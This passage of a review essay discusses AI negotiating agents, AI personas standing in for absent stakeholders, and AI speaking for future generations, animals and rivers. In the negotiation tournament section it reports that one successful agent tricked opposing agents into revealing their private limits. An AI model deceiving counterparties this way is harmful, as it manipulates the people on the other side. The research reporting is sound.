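The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice that they got worse deals. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave deals by Opus agents an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had produced them, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. That split could easily be chance, but it could also reflect a slight preference for the better deals, so the evidence that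 nobody noticed is fairly weak. It is still plausible, because used goods have no obvious correct price and few people would miss two or three dollars.

The participants were volunteers from a company that sells both models, and they traded with colleagues. Still, the main result matches that of the simulated negotiations, in which stronger models also tended to get better terms.

Liang and Xu found that when two models came from the same company, the more capable one usually got the larger share, but this did not hold between companies. The strongest model from Alibaba's Qwen family kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to other companies' best models, while Google's Gemini kept 48% as a seller and took 67% as a buyer. A principal who picks an agent by its rank on a general leaderboard could therefore end up with a weak negotiator.

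A good agent's success does not always come at someone else's expense. The chip-trading games in *Choose Your Agent*, by Zhu and colleagues (a different Zhu), allowed trades that benefited both sides, and delegates were better than people at proposing them. Players who didn't use AI gained 21.6% more when others in their group used a delegate.

### Friendly agents and ruthless ones

A principal can choose a delegate's instructions even without being able to choose its model. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), people from dozens of countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which then met one another in a round-robin tournament. The agents bargained over the price of a chair, the terms of a tenancy and a job offer. The first version of the study covered 253 participants and about 120,000 negotiations, and the version published in 2026 covers more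 than 180,000 negotiations. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the tournament shows how much the instructions matter, but not whether a stronger model would have won.

The researchers had another model score each set of instructions for warmth and dominance. Warm agents reached more deals, and they also earned more points overall in the tenancy and job negotiations, where the two sides could trade one issue against another. But when negotiations ended in a deal, warm agents got less for themselves and dominant ones got more. An agent called "The Art of the Deal" was told to be ruthless and ignore fairness. It did badly because other agents kept walking away, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

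One of the most successful agents at claiming value tricked its opponents into revealing their private limits. Falling for this is a more serious failure than answering a seller's question too freely, because a person would probably have recognised the trick. The opponents gave the agent some of the worst ratings in the tournament when the researchers asked how the negotiation had felt, but a principal who saw only the final price would have had no such warning.

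People chose their own instructions, so those who asked for warmth may also have written better instructions in other ways. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may count for less when one side has very poor alternatives. A landlord's agent could probably get good terms without being warm to a tenant who has nowhere else to live.

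In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of this came from the higher asking prices they set in their interviews. Anthropic notes that this finding is in some tension with an experiment by Alex Imas and colleagues, in which people wrote instructions for agents on both sides of a market. Results in that experiment were, if anything, more spread out than when people bargained for themselves.

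### Sending an agent tougher than oneself

The tenant may have a reason to give her agent instructions that misstate what she wants. Suppose she would pay £100, but the neighbour knows that her agent can't go above £70. He then has to choose between £70 and no sale. Economists call this strategic delegation. Such an agent fails the test of outcome equivalence because it gets her a different price from the one she would have got in person, even though she would prefer the agent's price.

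Problems start when the neighbour does the same. Each cell in this illustrative table lists the tenant's share of the £40 surplus first and the neighbour's second.

| | Neighbour's agent is cooperative | Neighbour's agent is firm |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant's agent is cooperative | 20, 20 | 10, 30 |
| Tenant's agent is firm | 30, 10 | 12, 12 |

If, for example, two firm agents reached a deal only 60% of the time and then split the £40 evenly, they would average £12 each. The tenant does better with a firm agent whichever kind the neighbour sends, because she gets £30 instead of £20 against a cooperative agent and £12 instead of £10 against a firm one. The same is true for the neighbour, so they both send firm agents and get £12 each, although two cooperative agents would have earned them £20 each. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, model the design of agents as a game of this kind,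 in which sensible individual choices can leave everybody worse off. They propose mediators that would steer designers towards better outcomes.

Whether real agents face these payoffs depends on how often the other side walks away. If a cooperative agent walked away from half of its negotiations with a firm one, the firm side could expect 15 instead of 30, which is less than the 20 it would get by cooperating. Two principals who had sent cooperative agents would then have no reason to change. The tournament results point in this direction. Less cooperative agents gained influence in Anthis and colleagues' budget discussions, but nobody there could walk away, and the group got a budget however stubborn its members were. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) found that aggression could also help when offers could be rejected. The players who gained most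 were statistical programs whose aggressive offers the others often rejected.

Liang and Xu provide the clearest evidence that instructions can shift the terms of a deal. In their negotiations, a deal lost value with every round of delay, and each agent's instructions stated how patient it was. These patience settings accounted for 90% of the explained variation in the agents' shares. A company that needs a contract urgently can still give its agent the instructions of one that can wait. But both agents in the experiment knew both settings. The neighbour can't see the tenant's instructions, so he can't check her agent's claim that £70 is final.

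Delegation can make people fairer or more selfish. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which people bargained more fairly when they had to programme an agent beforehand, perhaps because they couldn't react in anger to what the other side did. It also cites work in which delegation led to more selfish behaviour and even cheating.

### How much to tell an agent

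A principal must also decide how much to tell her own agent. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, study this choice with a mathematical model of two people who have to make a joint decision. Each person's preference is a single number, such as a rent increase. Each has an agent that starts from the model prior and moves towards its principal's preference as she tells it more:

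Agent's expected position = λ × principal's preference + (1 − λ) × model prior

λ is 0 if a person tells her agent nothing and 1 if she tells it everything. The decision is the average of the two agents' positions. Each person wants to minimise the squared distance between the decision and her own preference, plus a penalty for informing her agent. The penalty rises more and more steeply as she tells the agent more, and is infinite if she tells it everything.

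Suppose the model prior is a 5% rent increase. With the cost formula from the researchers' simulations, −ln(1 − λ), two tenants who each make the best choice given what the other does would end up as follows.

| First tenant wants | Second tenant wants | First tenant's λ | Second tenant's λ | Decision with agents | Decision in person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 3% | 2% |
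| 2% | 8% | 0.89 | 0.89 | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 4.5% | 0.81 | 0 | 3.8% | 3.25% |

The tenants in the first row agree completely but get an increase that neither wants. Each relies partly on the other to inform an agent, so both agents stay too close to the prior. The tenants in the second row disagree, so each has to tell the agent more to counter the other, and the decision is the same as if they had attended. The model's main result is that people on opposite sides of the prior disclose more than people on the same side, though nobody discloses everything.

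In the third row, the second tenant tells his agent nothing and ends up with a decision closer to his view than he would have got in person. He benefits because his opinion is near the model's default and his neighbour's agent understates hers. Chen and colleagues prove that, for both people taken together, a decision made through agents can never fit their preferences better than one made in person. Agents can still be worth using if attending is enough of a burden. For the two tenants who agree, the burden on each would have to exceed about 2.1, on a scale where a decision one percentage point off counts as 1.

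The model covers only two people, gives them equal weight, and lets them withhold information but not lie. A real tenant who wanted a 2% increase could tell her agent that she wanted none, and with a simple average that would often bring the decision closer to 2%. The agents in the model also don't bargain. In a negotiation, the tenant would have another reason to withhold information, since the other side's agent may extract whatever she has told her own.

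## Can an AI raise the views of groups missing from the room?

A tenant with an AI delegate can complain when it misrepresents her. A model that speaks as "a subtenant" represents a type of person, and no subtenant authorised it. It could still help the committee, for instance by reminding it that some subtenants will lose their rooms if the rent goes up. But even if the committee finds this objection helpful, it may not know whether any subtenant would make it.

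### Representing arguments instead of people

The theory that someone can represent a discourse fits this task quite well. *Discursive Representation* (Dryzek and Niemeyer, 2008) begins with the singer Bono, who said he represented many people in Africa who had never asked him to. Nobody elected him, and most of those people don't know what he proposes. Dryzek and Niemeyer think his claim makes more sense if he represents a discourse about Africa, one that portrays Africans as victims of an unjust world with a claim on the conscience of the rich. Perhaps few Africans think of themselves that way.

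A discourse, in this sense, is a shared way of understanding an issue. It includes assumptions about who can act, what motivates them and how they relate to one another, and it usually has its own metaphors. One discourse about the tenants' building might present it as an asset that needs upkeep, and another as a home that nobody should be priced out of. A tenant can hold both. Dryzek and Niemeyer describe a government employee who prefers one party on moral grounds but votes for its rival to protect his or her job. The vote expresses only one of these concerns, so a forum that included both discourses would represent more of the person.

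Dryzek and Niemeyer argue that a forum should hear every relevant discourse, however many people hold it. Suppose 15 of 20 tenants see their block as an asset, four see it as a home and one sees it as a historic building. A committee looking for faults in a repair plan needs to hear all three kinds of objection, though headcount may be a fair way to divide votes. Dividing speaking time by headcount could also do harm, because groups that lean one way tend to become more extreme as they talk (group polarisation). Dryzek and Niemeyer add that a decision may benefit from a viewpoint nobody holds. The Catholic Church used to appoint a devil's advocate to argue against proposed saints, presumably for this reason.

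If an objection can be valuable whether or not anybody holds it, an AI can raise it without anybody's permission. This is probably the best argument for using software in this role, but it doesn't justify telling the committee that subtenants hold the objection.

Dryzek and Niemeyer proposed a "Chamber of Discourses" made up of human representatives. One way to choose them is Q methodology, in which people sort 35 to 60 statements about an issue from "most agree" to "most disagree". Researchers then use statistics to find patterns in the rankings, treat each pattern as a discourse, and calculate how closely each person matches it. In a study of Russia in the late 1990s, the person closest to a discourse called "chastened democracy" was a public relations manager, who scored 70 out of 100. A student and a construction worker who claimed not to care about politics tied for closest to "authoritarian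 development". Recruiting by age, income and education, the characteristics AI personas often start from, might have missed these people, since people with different social characteristics don't necessarily think differently.

Dryzek and Niemeyer accept that this method has a problem of authorisation, because social scientists choose the representatives. They suggest asking people who closely match a discourse whether the written description of it fits them, and perhaps letting them pick their own spokesperson. Representatives may change their minds, but they have to justify the change in terms that make sense within the discourse. An environmentalist who switches from talking about the intrinsic value of nature to talking about its economic benefits may fail this test. So would an agent for the subtenants that came to defend the rent increase because it protects property values. Subtenants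 could spot this in the transcript, so the test would work for software too.

Researchers have started to try language models in this role. Veri's *Testing LLMs as Discursive Agents in Deliberative Processes* models agents on ways of reasoning observed in real citizens' assemblies, to test whether they can stand in for perspectives that a small forum lacks. In a similar pilot by Flechtner, with personas built from assembly members, discussion did not bring the agents measurably closer to agreement on policies. Flechtner argues that using an AI to represent a missing perspective assumes that it weighs trade-offs as a holder of that perspective would, and that it takes in what the others say. The second assumption matters much less if the AI only raises objections and leaves people to discuss them.

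### Three invented stakeholders at a student assembly

In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tested a tool of that kind on 19 students at an American university during a three-day student assembly on how the campus should meet its climate targets. The students were paid volunteers, and most already cared a great deal about the environment. No staff or lecturers took part. At an earlier student assembly, participants had struggled to play absent people convincingly.

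The test took one hour. The students sat in four groups and spent the first 30 minutes drafting questions for a panel of experts while the tool recorded and transcribed what they said. It then sent the transcript to GPT-4o, with instructions to invent three people whose perspectives were missing. None could be an undergraduate, and at least one had to have little interest in sustainability. Each had a life story, an income, a job and a political leaning.

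The students read the three biographies aloud and picked one person to hear from. The tool then displayed, in the first person, that person's objections to the discussion and the points they thought it had missed. In one example, a local business owner objected that the students had talked a lot about student activism and very little about costs. The group discussed whether to take these concerns into account. Finally, the facilitator could ask the tool to write a question for the experts from that person's point of view, and the group decided whether to use it.

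The students rated the session highly, apparently on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What the students rated | Average | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sparked discussion about missing perspectives | 6.16 | 5.71 to 6.60 |
| Easy to use, with clear outputs | 6.05 | 5.71 to 6.39 |
| Engaging and thought-provoking | 5.83 | 5.44 to 6.23 |
| Useful overall | 5.61 | 5.19 to 6.03 |
| Usefulness of the AI's questions | 5.42 | 4.98 to 5.87 |

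Some of the AI's questions influenced what the groups wanted to ask the panel. Several of the invented people owned small businesses and asked how the university could avoid burdening firms like theirs. One group then proposed a question about making sustainable practices affordable for smaller institutions, and another asked how the university's policies might affect small businesses nearby. But the groups rejected most of the AI's questions, and students complained that the AI's questions were too general or repeated their own. Fulay and Roy suggest making them more specific. They had instructed the model to keep its questions "relatively general" and not too specific to the person's background, so part of this problem should be easy to fix.

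The students also seem to have thought seriously about the personas. After reading about a facilities worker, one student said that such people know more about where waste happens than the university's president does. Another argued that a business owner named Tony did care about climate change but couldn't afford to act on it. The students sometimes disagreed with the personas, especially those that seemed selfish, and got less out of those with views close to their own.

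Fulay and Roy did not ask any business owners or university staff whether they recognised themselves in the portrayals, so the ratings show only that the students found the tool useful. Even a thought-provoking portrayal can be wrong. A real facilities worker, for example, might have been more worried about staffing than about waste.

The students' attitudes also changed. On surveys taken before the assembly and again after the session, their empathy for people with different perspectives on sustainability rose from 5.47 to 6.11, and their empathy for people who disagreed with them rose from 4.84 to 5.53. They also became less inclined to say that people who don't prioritise sustainability are harming society. Fulay and Roy do not credit these changes to the tool, because the students had spent the day in other discussions and there was no comparison group. Students said that talking to one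 another had influenced them too. Any reminder to think about absent people may have much the same effect, so a better experiment would have some groups spend the same half hour on role-play, which Fulay and Roy suggest, or on listing who was absent.

### Personas from a national survey

GPT-4o had invented the business owner and the facilities worker, who appeared only after the students' first discussion. Xia, Wang and colleagues criticise both features in *Consensus or Diversity?*. Their team at Delft University of Technology built its personas from a climate survey of more than 12,000 people, calibrated to match the Dutch population. An algorithm grouped the respondents by their backgrounds, attitudes and arguments, and a model wrote a profile of each group. This is closer to what Dryzek and Niemeyer had in mind, because people's arguments helped define the groups.

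The Delft system also intervened while people were still talking. Participants typed in a chatroom, which froze for 30 seconds after every two and a half minutes of typing. During each pause, the AI compared the conversation with its list of personas, chose the one most likely to be missing, and worked out what that persona would object to. It searched for evidence in a collection of documents that covered both sides, then posted a card describing the persona, followed by the persona's counterarguments. It kept a record of the points it had raised to avoid repeating them.

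For comparison, the researchers built a second AI that looked for consensus. It used the same documents but summarised what the group agreed on, noted any remaining disagreements and suggested a compromise. Sixteen master's students, in four groups of four, tried both AIs. Each group held two sessions of five rounds, one on whether to make homeowners improve their homes' energy performance and one on whether to build more wind farms in the North Sea.

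The researchers tested whether the AI that raised missing views would reduce group polarisation, in which discussion pushes a group further in the direction it already leaned, for example from slightly to strongly against wind farms. Fewer students moved further in their group's direction with this AI than with the consensus-seeking AI, and most groups became more moderate. With the consensus-seeking AI, two of the four groups became more extreme, most clearly one in which three of the four members had opposed the policy from the start. About as many students moved against their group's leaning with each AI. Hearing the missing views therefore seems to have kept some students from going along with their group, but not to have persuaded many to take the other side.

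The students also rated how much each AI helped with the two main causes of polarisation, which are hearing arguments mostly from one side and wanting to fit in. The AI that raised missing views scored higher than the consensus-seeking AI on both, with 5.17 against 3.98 for one-sided arguments and 4.50 against 3.86 for the pressure to fit in. Students said they learned more from the missing views and understood other people's reasons better, but they reported no more respect or empathy for those people. They found the consensus-seeking AI better at identifying common ground.

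The gap on arguments is less impressive than it looks, because the questions covered things like whether the AI had introduced new arguments, and the researchers had designed only one of the two AIs to do that. The evidence on polarisation comes from four groups, which didn't all start from similar positions, and Xia and colleagues call their findings descriptive and not conclusive. No group talked without an AI, so the two groups that became more extreme might have done so without one. Moderation also isn't always an improvement, since a group that strongly opposes a bad policy at the start has little reason to soften its position.

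The experiment also can't separate the effect of the personas from that of their arguments, because counterarguments and evidence followed every card. Xia and colleagues suspect that the personas had little social influence because they lacked the presence of real group members. If that is right, a plain list of well-sourced objections might have worked nearly as well.

### Reporting disagreement instead of resolving it

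Once a committee has heard a missing view, it has to decide how to respond. The consensus-seeking AI at Delft looked for a compromise, and the Habermas Machine writes a statement that everyone can accept. KITA AI, the policy tool that Mayoral-Macau, Curto and colleagues describe, instead treats a failure to agree as a result worth reporting.

KITA AI starts with a list of stakeholders, either proposed by a model or supplied by the user. Each stakeholder has a demographic identity and a system of values. Agents playing the stakeholders debate policy proposals under formal rules. An objection must quote the argument it attacks, and an unanswered objection counts as conceded. The software maps how the arguments relate, and a proposal becomes a point of consensus only if the arguments that contradict it have been reconciled. The final report presents the competing proposals and assesses them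 by several standards, including the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals.

Suppose the tenants would pay 3 per cent more for a new roof, but the subtenants reject any increase that tenants could pass on to them. A system designed to find consensus might produce "repairs should be affordable for everyone", which nobody would oppose. A report of the disagreement seems much more useful to the committee, because it would show that the committee has to choose between protecting the subtenants from the increase and letting the tenants recover the cost.

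But reporting disagreement only helps if the agents express it. According to Flechtner, agents in group discussions rarely defended incompatible positions, and what looked like disagreement was usually several agents developing different parts of the same view. Under KITA AI's rule about unanswered objections, if the subtenants' agent overlooks an objection, the record will also show that it conceded the point, although no subtenant did.

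The list of stakeholders matters even more because "a missing voice cannot be recovered downstream", as Mayoral-Macau and colleagues put it. If the list has tenants, a landlord and a roofer but no subtenants, the debate may look thorough and still leave out the people with the most to lose. KITA AI's developers have tested it on past policy debates, limiting its web searches to earlier dates and sometimes altering the scenario to check that the model was not just reproducing memorized events. They report no trial with policymakers and warn users not to treat its output as a consultation with the population.

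### The substitution objection

One student at the campus assembly feared that the tool could stifle diverse views by becoming "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices". Fulay and Roy also worry that organisations might rely on AI instead of recruiting people with different views. An organiser short of time and money will be tempted to use a persona, because it costs almost nothing and is available at any hour.

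Better models would not remove this objection. Even if an agent portrayed the subtenants perfectly, they would still have no vote, no chance to hear the other side and no way to turn down a compromise made on their behalf. For now, the portrayals are also likely to be worst for the groups most often absent, since models tend to predict minority views less accurately. A later version of *The Empty Chair* reports in its abstract that participants doubted models could characterise underrepresented groups accurately. Fulay and Roy add that a clumsy portrayal could lower listeners' opinion of the view it was meant to support, and that the people portrayed have no control over how they are portrayed.

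The student who raised the objection also suggested that the tool "bring up missing points" instead of presenting them as the views of a fully imagined person. The committee would then read that a rent increase might force subtenants out, without a fictional subtenant saying so. Dryzek and Niemeyer's argument supports this version, because they defend hearing an objection regardless of who holds it. If the personas themselves had little influence, as was suspected at Delft, not much would be lost by dropping them.

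Other students, however, valued the biographies because they turned an abstract concern into a person with a real problem. One wanted to hear from a business owner because the persona seemed to represent "people like my mom". A facilitator proposed keeping the biographies but making clear that they were fiction by presenting the exercise openly as role-play. That seems reasonable for a discussion meant to make students think. For a committee about to vote on the rent, a plain list of points is safer because nobody could mistake it for testimony.

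Neither change would stop an organiser from skipping the work of inviting people. At the campus assembly, the tool often suggested the university's facilities staff, whom the organisers could presumably have invited. An organiser could run such a tool early enough to recruit people, and use its output as a list of who to contact.

When people can't or won't come to a meeting, someone can talk to them beforehand. In *Filling the Empty Chair*, a project with the Municipality of Rotterdam, Blom (2025) designed "digital representatives" for meetings with city officials. The instructions in the appendix tell the model to speak for personas drawn from conversations with residents, whereas GPT-4o invented Tony. The residents didn't elect their personas either, but the city could go back and ask them whether the agent had given a fair account of what they said.

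## Can an AI speak for future generations, animals or rivers?

Officials in Rotterdam can ask residents whether an agent spoke for them fairly, but they can't ask the fish in the harbour or the people who will live in the city in 2090. Other people have usually spoken for animals and future generations.

In New Zealand, a 2017 Act made the Whanganui River a legal person and created an office of two guardians to act in its name. The Crown nominates one, and the Māori tribes with interests in the river nominate the other. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) argues that declaring a river a person achieves nothing unless the law also gives people the job of acting for it. In Ecuador, any citizen may sue on behalf of the country's ecosystems.

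Other arrangements give the speaker no legal power. In an interspecies council, a method that Phoebe Tickell created in Britain in 2021, each participant speaks for an animal, a plant or a part of the landscape. *Interspecies Council*, an entry in Participedia's online catalogue of democratic methods, describes a council on the River Roding. The 24 participants all had links to the river and introduced themselves as soil, a tufted duck, a reed warbler and so on. They took no vote. Organisers send out a short briefing on each species beforehand but don't choose people for their knowledge of ecology, so listeners often can't tell whether a statement rests on science or imagination. The entry warns that listeners may give such statements too much authority. Participedia's *Species Ambassador* reports that 132 people in Denmark have each learned about one wild species so that they can speak up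 for it in public.

### A student who bargained for later groups

A game played by students in Japan provides the clearest evidence that a speaker for the future can change a decision. *Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, 2016) had groups of three students play one after another, like generations. Each group chose between option A and option B, which paid 900 yen less, and then shared the money among its members. Each time a group chose A, both options paid 900 yen less for every later group.

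| Choices | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All choose A | 3,600 | 2,700 | 1,800 | 900 | 0 | 9,000 |
| All choose B | 2,700 | 2,700 | 2,700 | 2,700 | 2,700 | 13,500 |

In 35 groups, one member drew a card with instructions to bargain for later groups. The other 25 groups had no such representative. B won in 60% of the groups with a representative and 28% of those without.

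The representatives were outnumbered two to one, and because they were paid from the same pot as everyone else, they stood to lose about 300 yen if their group chose B. Their presence also seems to have changed other people's views. By the end of the discussion, 54% of the other members in their groups favoured B, compared with 28% of students in groups without a representative. Groups without a representative chose B only when a questionnaire had classed all three members as cooperative, and even then in just 7 of 16 cases. In groups with a representative, the number of cooperative members made no clear difference.

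About 30% of the representatives ended up favouring A, against the interests of the groups they were supposed to speak for.

The 60 groups came from only 12 sequences, and each could see what earlier groups had chosen, so the evidence is weaker than 60 independent groups would provide. Part of the effect may also have come from the reminder that later groups existed, which a written notice could have given instead. Koirala, Timilsina and Kotani (2021), in *Deliberative forms of democracy and intergenerational sustainability dilemma*, used the same game without a representative. Groups chose the sustainable option more often when they talked before voting, and much more often when they also had to account for their choice to later groups.

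### Getting the future wrong and ignoring it

Everybody in Kamijo's game knew that the later groups wanted more money. A representative could hardly get their interests wrong, and the main danger was that the others wouldn't care. *The Politics of Non‐Existence* (Setälä, 2024) treats these as separate problems. Misrepresentation means getting future interests wrong, through ignorance or bias or because it suits the speaker. Negligence means failing to give those interests proper weight. It can happen because nobody raises them, because nobody looks into a policy's consequences, or because people understand the consequences and vote for the policy anyway.

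Suppose the tenants' committee is considering delaying the new roof for ten years. A member who says the tenants of 2090 will want slate may be misrepresenting them, since they might prefer solar tiles. The committee is negligent if it knows the delay will rot the timbers but delays anyway so that today's tenants don't have to pay for the roof.

An AI seems best suited to preventing negligence that comes from inattention. It could read every proposal, ask what each would do in fifty years and raise the answer at every meeting. It could also correct some misrepresentation by finding a surveyor's forecast that the committee had missed. But part of the problem is a matter of judgement that no forecast can settle, such as how much a dry flat in 2090 should count against a lower rent now.

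There is less reason to expect an AI to help when people have heard the argument but don't want to make the sacrifices it calls for. Setälä points out that future people can't vote a politician out, or even object to what somebody says in their name. Between 2001 and 2006, Israel's parliament had a commissioner for future generations with the power to delay policy. The post lasted one parliamentary term, and an AI would be even easier to remove. Officially, the post was abolished because of doubts about the commissioner's legitimacy, but Setälä suggests that some of the commissioner's views may have upset powerful present-day interests.

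### Speaking without a vote

In *Could AI Speak on Behalf of Future Humans?*, Scheuermann and Aristidou (2024) suggest giving AI systems that represent future people and the natural world a speaking part in discussions among policymakers. They argue that groups make better decisions when they hear more perspectives, and that these absent parties are affected by decisions they can't comment on. Generative models can turn data about them into speech, text or pictures that people at a meeting can respond to. The proposal goes further than a London exhibition for which the conservation charity WWF used AI to show possible futures for Britain's environment.

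They separate the right to speak from the right to decide, which produces four possible roles.

| Role | Can speak | Can decide | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitator | No | No | Sets aside time on the agenda for absent parties |
| Consultant | Yes | No | Advises on how a city's growth would affect ecosystems |
| Optimizer | No | Yes | Divides conservation money among projects |
| Collaborator | Yes | Yes | Makes proposals and votes on a wildlife board |

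The consultant role is the easiest to defend, because people can reject its advice. Scheuermann and Aristidou accept that the two roles with decision rights raise difficult ethical and legal questions, but they are too generous in expecting the optimizer to be free from subjective bias. Somebody has to decide whether it should maximise the number of species saved or the quality of their habitat, and that choice may change which projects get the money.

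As safeguards, they also propose that developers disclose their data, that users learn how the systems work, and that the affected parties and outside experts help train the AI, check its output and decide what rights it gets. A neglected group of customers could take part in this, but when the affected parties are unborn, the experts would have to do it without them.

### An estuary, a koala and letters from 2050

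Researchers have mostly tested AI in a role similar to the consultant's. In *Exploring a biocentric LLM-based assistant in environmental decision-making*, Felix, Correia and Pedroso-Roussado (2026) built an assistant using ecological data about the Tagus Estuary, beside Lisbon, and instructed it to put ecological concerns first. Participants had to recommend a site for a new university campus with help from either this assistant or one that put human concerns first.

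The two groups did not differ significantly in the sites they recommended, but people who used the ecological assistant thought more about the environment when they justified their choice. ITI's *Can AI Speak for Nature?* concludes that an AI can influence how people decide even when the outcome stays the same. That may be true, though some participants could have been repeating what they had just read. Better reasons might still matter if someone later held the university to them, but otherwise they would not change the outcome for the estuary.

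*Probing More-Than-Human Representation in Crisis Resilience Planning* (Tran, Tirado Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop in Australia where 15 researchers in human-computer interaction questioned an AI koala about bushfires. Its designers had interviewed specialists and written its identity, tone and limits into a prompt. The researchers found it hard to accept a koala that had an American accent and tended to lecture. They thought it was better at teaching than at advocacy, which they expected to involve challenging people's assumptions. They also stopped talking to each other while it spoke, so it dominated the conversation when it should have been one participant among several.

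Human-like chatbots tend to hold people's attention and create an emotional connection, according to *Wild Narratives* (2024), a study of animal chatbots. But one workshop participant worried about turning animals into "Disney characters", and another idea from the discussion was that a ranger or narrator might suit some settings better than a talking koala. Before they met the koala, participants had also discussed how to represent other species without chatbots. Two groups chose a gum tree, and one of them proposed showing its effects through fire simulations and scenes of a landscape without it. These might give planners more useful information than a talking tree would.

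The largest experiment, reported in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026), tested whether emotional connection changes what people do. Researchers showed 1,654 American parents two versions of the year 2050, one in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it hadn't. Some parents read a factual report. Others read letters that GPT-4 had written in the voice of a stranger living in 2050 or of their own child as an adult.

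The letters raised parents' empathy for people living in 2050 by 0.63 points when they came from a stranger and by 0.54 when they came from the parent's own child. Support for a package of climate policies barely moved. On a scale from 1 to 7, it was 0.01 and 0.05 points lower in the two letter groups than among parents who read the report, and the margins of error make a rise of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. Letter readers were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to give a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity, but that difference could easily be chance. Letters from a parent's own child worked no better than letters from a stranger.

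As planned, the analysis included only parents who had opened both versions of the future. That left 659 who read the report, but only 515 and 480 in the two groups who read letters, so more parents apparently dropped out of the letter groups. Those who stayed may have been more sympathetic from the start. If so, the true gain in empathy was smaller than it appears, and it is more striking that even these readers didn't become more supportive of the policies.

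The letters may have weakened their own effect by making the good future seem less likely. Parents who read them rated it less likely than parents who read the report did, by 0.42 points for the stranger's letters and 0.30 for the child's. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it is only a possible explanation. But the main result fits Setälä's distinction, because the letters made the future more vivid without making parents more willing to pay for it.

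Kamijo's representatives did get people to give up money. Unlike a letter, they had a say in the decision, could answer objections and would lose money along with everyone else. The sacrifice was also tiny compared with higher taxes, so the result doesn't show that a human speaker could have persuaded the parents.

### Why the principal can't confirm any of this

The tenant can read what her agent wrote and object, but a river can't. Outcome equivalence doesn't help either, because a river has no opinions to bring to a meeting, so nobody can say how the meeting would have gone if the river had taken part. Without stated wishes to follow, an agent for the river can only act as a trustee.

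Future people will have opinions, and some are easy to guess, such as a preference for clean water. Some people will be able to check what an AI said for them. The children in the letter experiment will be adults in 2050 and can say then whether the letters were right, but that will be about 25 years too late to affect the decision. People born further in the future raise what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. A major policy changes where people live and whom they meet, and therefore which children they have. Two climate policies would eventually lead to two different populations, so no single group could judge between them. People also get used to what they inherit, so tenants who have never seen a swift may not miss them.

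Animals can show some preferences. Scientists measure how heavy a door a hen will push open to reach a nest. If the swifts stop nesting under the new roof, it probably doesn't suit them. Technology for decoding animal calls may add to this evidence, but Bioneers' *Listening Is Not Neutral* warns that constant monitoring can distress animals and that artificial replies could frighten or confuse them. Even a perfect translation of an alarm call would show only that the bird is alarmed, not what it would accept in exchange for a quieter building, because the bird has no concept of such a deal.

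A river has no preferences of this kind, as far as anyone knows. Scientists can measure its flow, oxygen levels and fish populations, but someone has to decide what matters before calling one condition better *for the river* than another.

### Whoever writes the prompt

Suppose a town is considering whether to remove an old weir and sets up an agent to speak for the river. The town instructs the agent to score each option from 0 to 100 for the fish that migrate upstream and for the birds that use the wetland behind the weir.

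| Option | Migrating fish | Wetland birds |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the weir | 90 | 30 |
| Keep the weir | 20 | 80 |

If fish and birds count equally, removing the weir scores 60 and keeping it scores 50, so the agent says the river wants to flow freely. If fish count for 40% and birds for 60%, keeping the weir wins by 56 to 54, and the agent argues just as persuasively for the wetland. Measurements of the river can't show which weights are right, so whoever writes the agent's instructions decides what the agent says the river wants.

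This objection applies to real systems too. The Tagus researchers produced opposite kinds of advice by building one assistant around the estuary's ecology and another around human concerns. A developer who wanted to build on a marsh could surely write a prompt for an assistant that speaks for the estuary and supports the development. Participedia's *Nature Perspectives* describes a British organisation that builds "digital minds" for museum specimens, plants, a river and a rock. It bases them on scientific evidence, and they tell users when scientists disagree. But it also gives each one desires and fears, using a protocol it doesn't publish. This may do no harm in a museum, where no decision depends on the conversation, but in a planning inquiry nobody could examine where those desires came from. The organisation hopes to support decisions in future but doesn't yet.

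People who speak for nature make the same choices, often without noticing. Publishing the agent's criteria would at least let the town argue about whether fish should count for 40% or 50%. Telling the agent only to "speak as the river" is worse, because the agent will apply whatever weights are implied by what people usually write about rivers.

### What could take the place of an answer

Written criteria therefore show where the value judgement lies, but not whether it is correct. Ecological data can test the agent's factual claims. According to Karma HQ, an AI avatar of the Rio Sagrado, a river in Brazil, draws on more than 20 scientific papers and is meant to work alongside sensors in the water. Other projects use AI to process ecological data without having it speak for nature. The *More-than-Human Policy Reader* uses a language model to compare environmental impact assessments with records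 of local wildlife, and *AI Librarian for Ecological Archives*, a project with Natural Resources Wales, turns old survey reports into records that planners can cite.

The town could also check the agent's forecasts against what happens. If the agent predicts that salmon will return within five years of the weir's removal, the town can count the salmon. Accurate forecasts would be a reason to trust the agent's predictions about salmon, but not its judgment about whether salmon matter more than the birds. The agent may also overlook species that nobody has counted if it relies on wildlife records, because people report birds far more often than soil fungi.

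Another option is to have several delegates with different briefs. Setälä stresses that future generations will have conflicting interests, and recommends giving them several representatives who can first confer among themselves. In *Council of Forest*, a digital artwork presented by ADAF, AI trees, fungi, rivers and animals discuss the future of a Swedish biosphere reserve. The artists based the voices partly on interviews with reindeer herders, forest owners and others who know the land. The town could give the fish one agent and the birds another, so that the committee hears about conflicts between their interests that a single score would hide.

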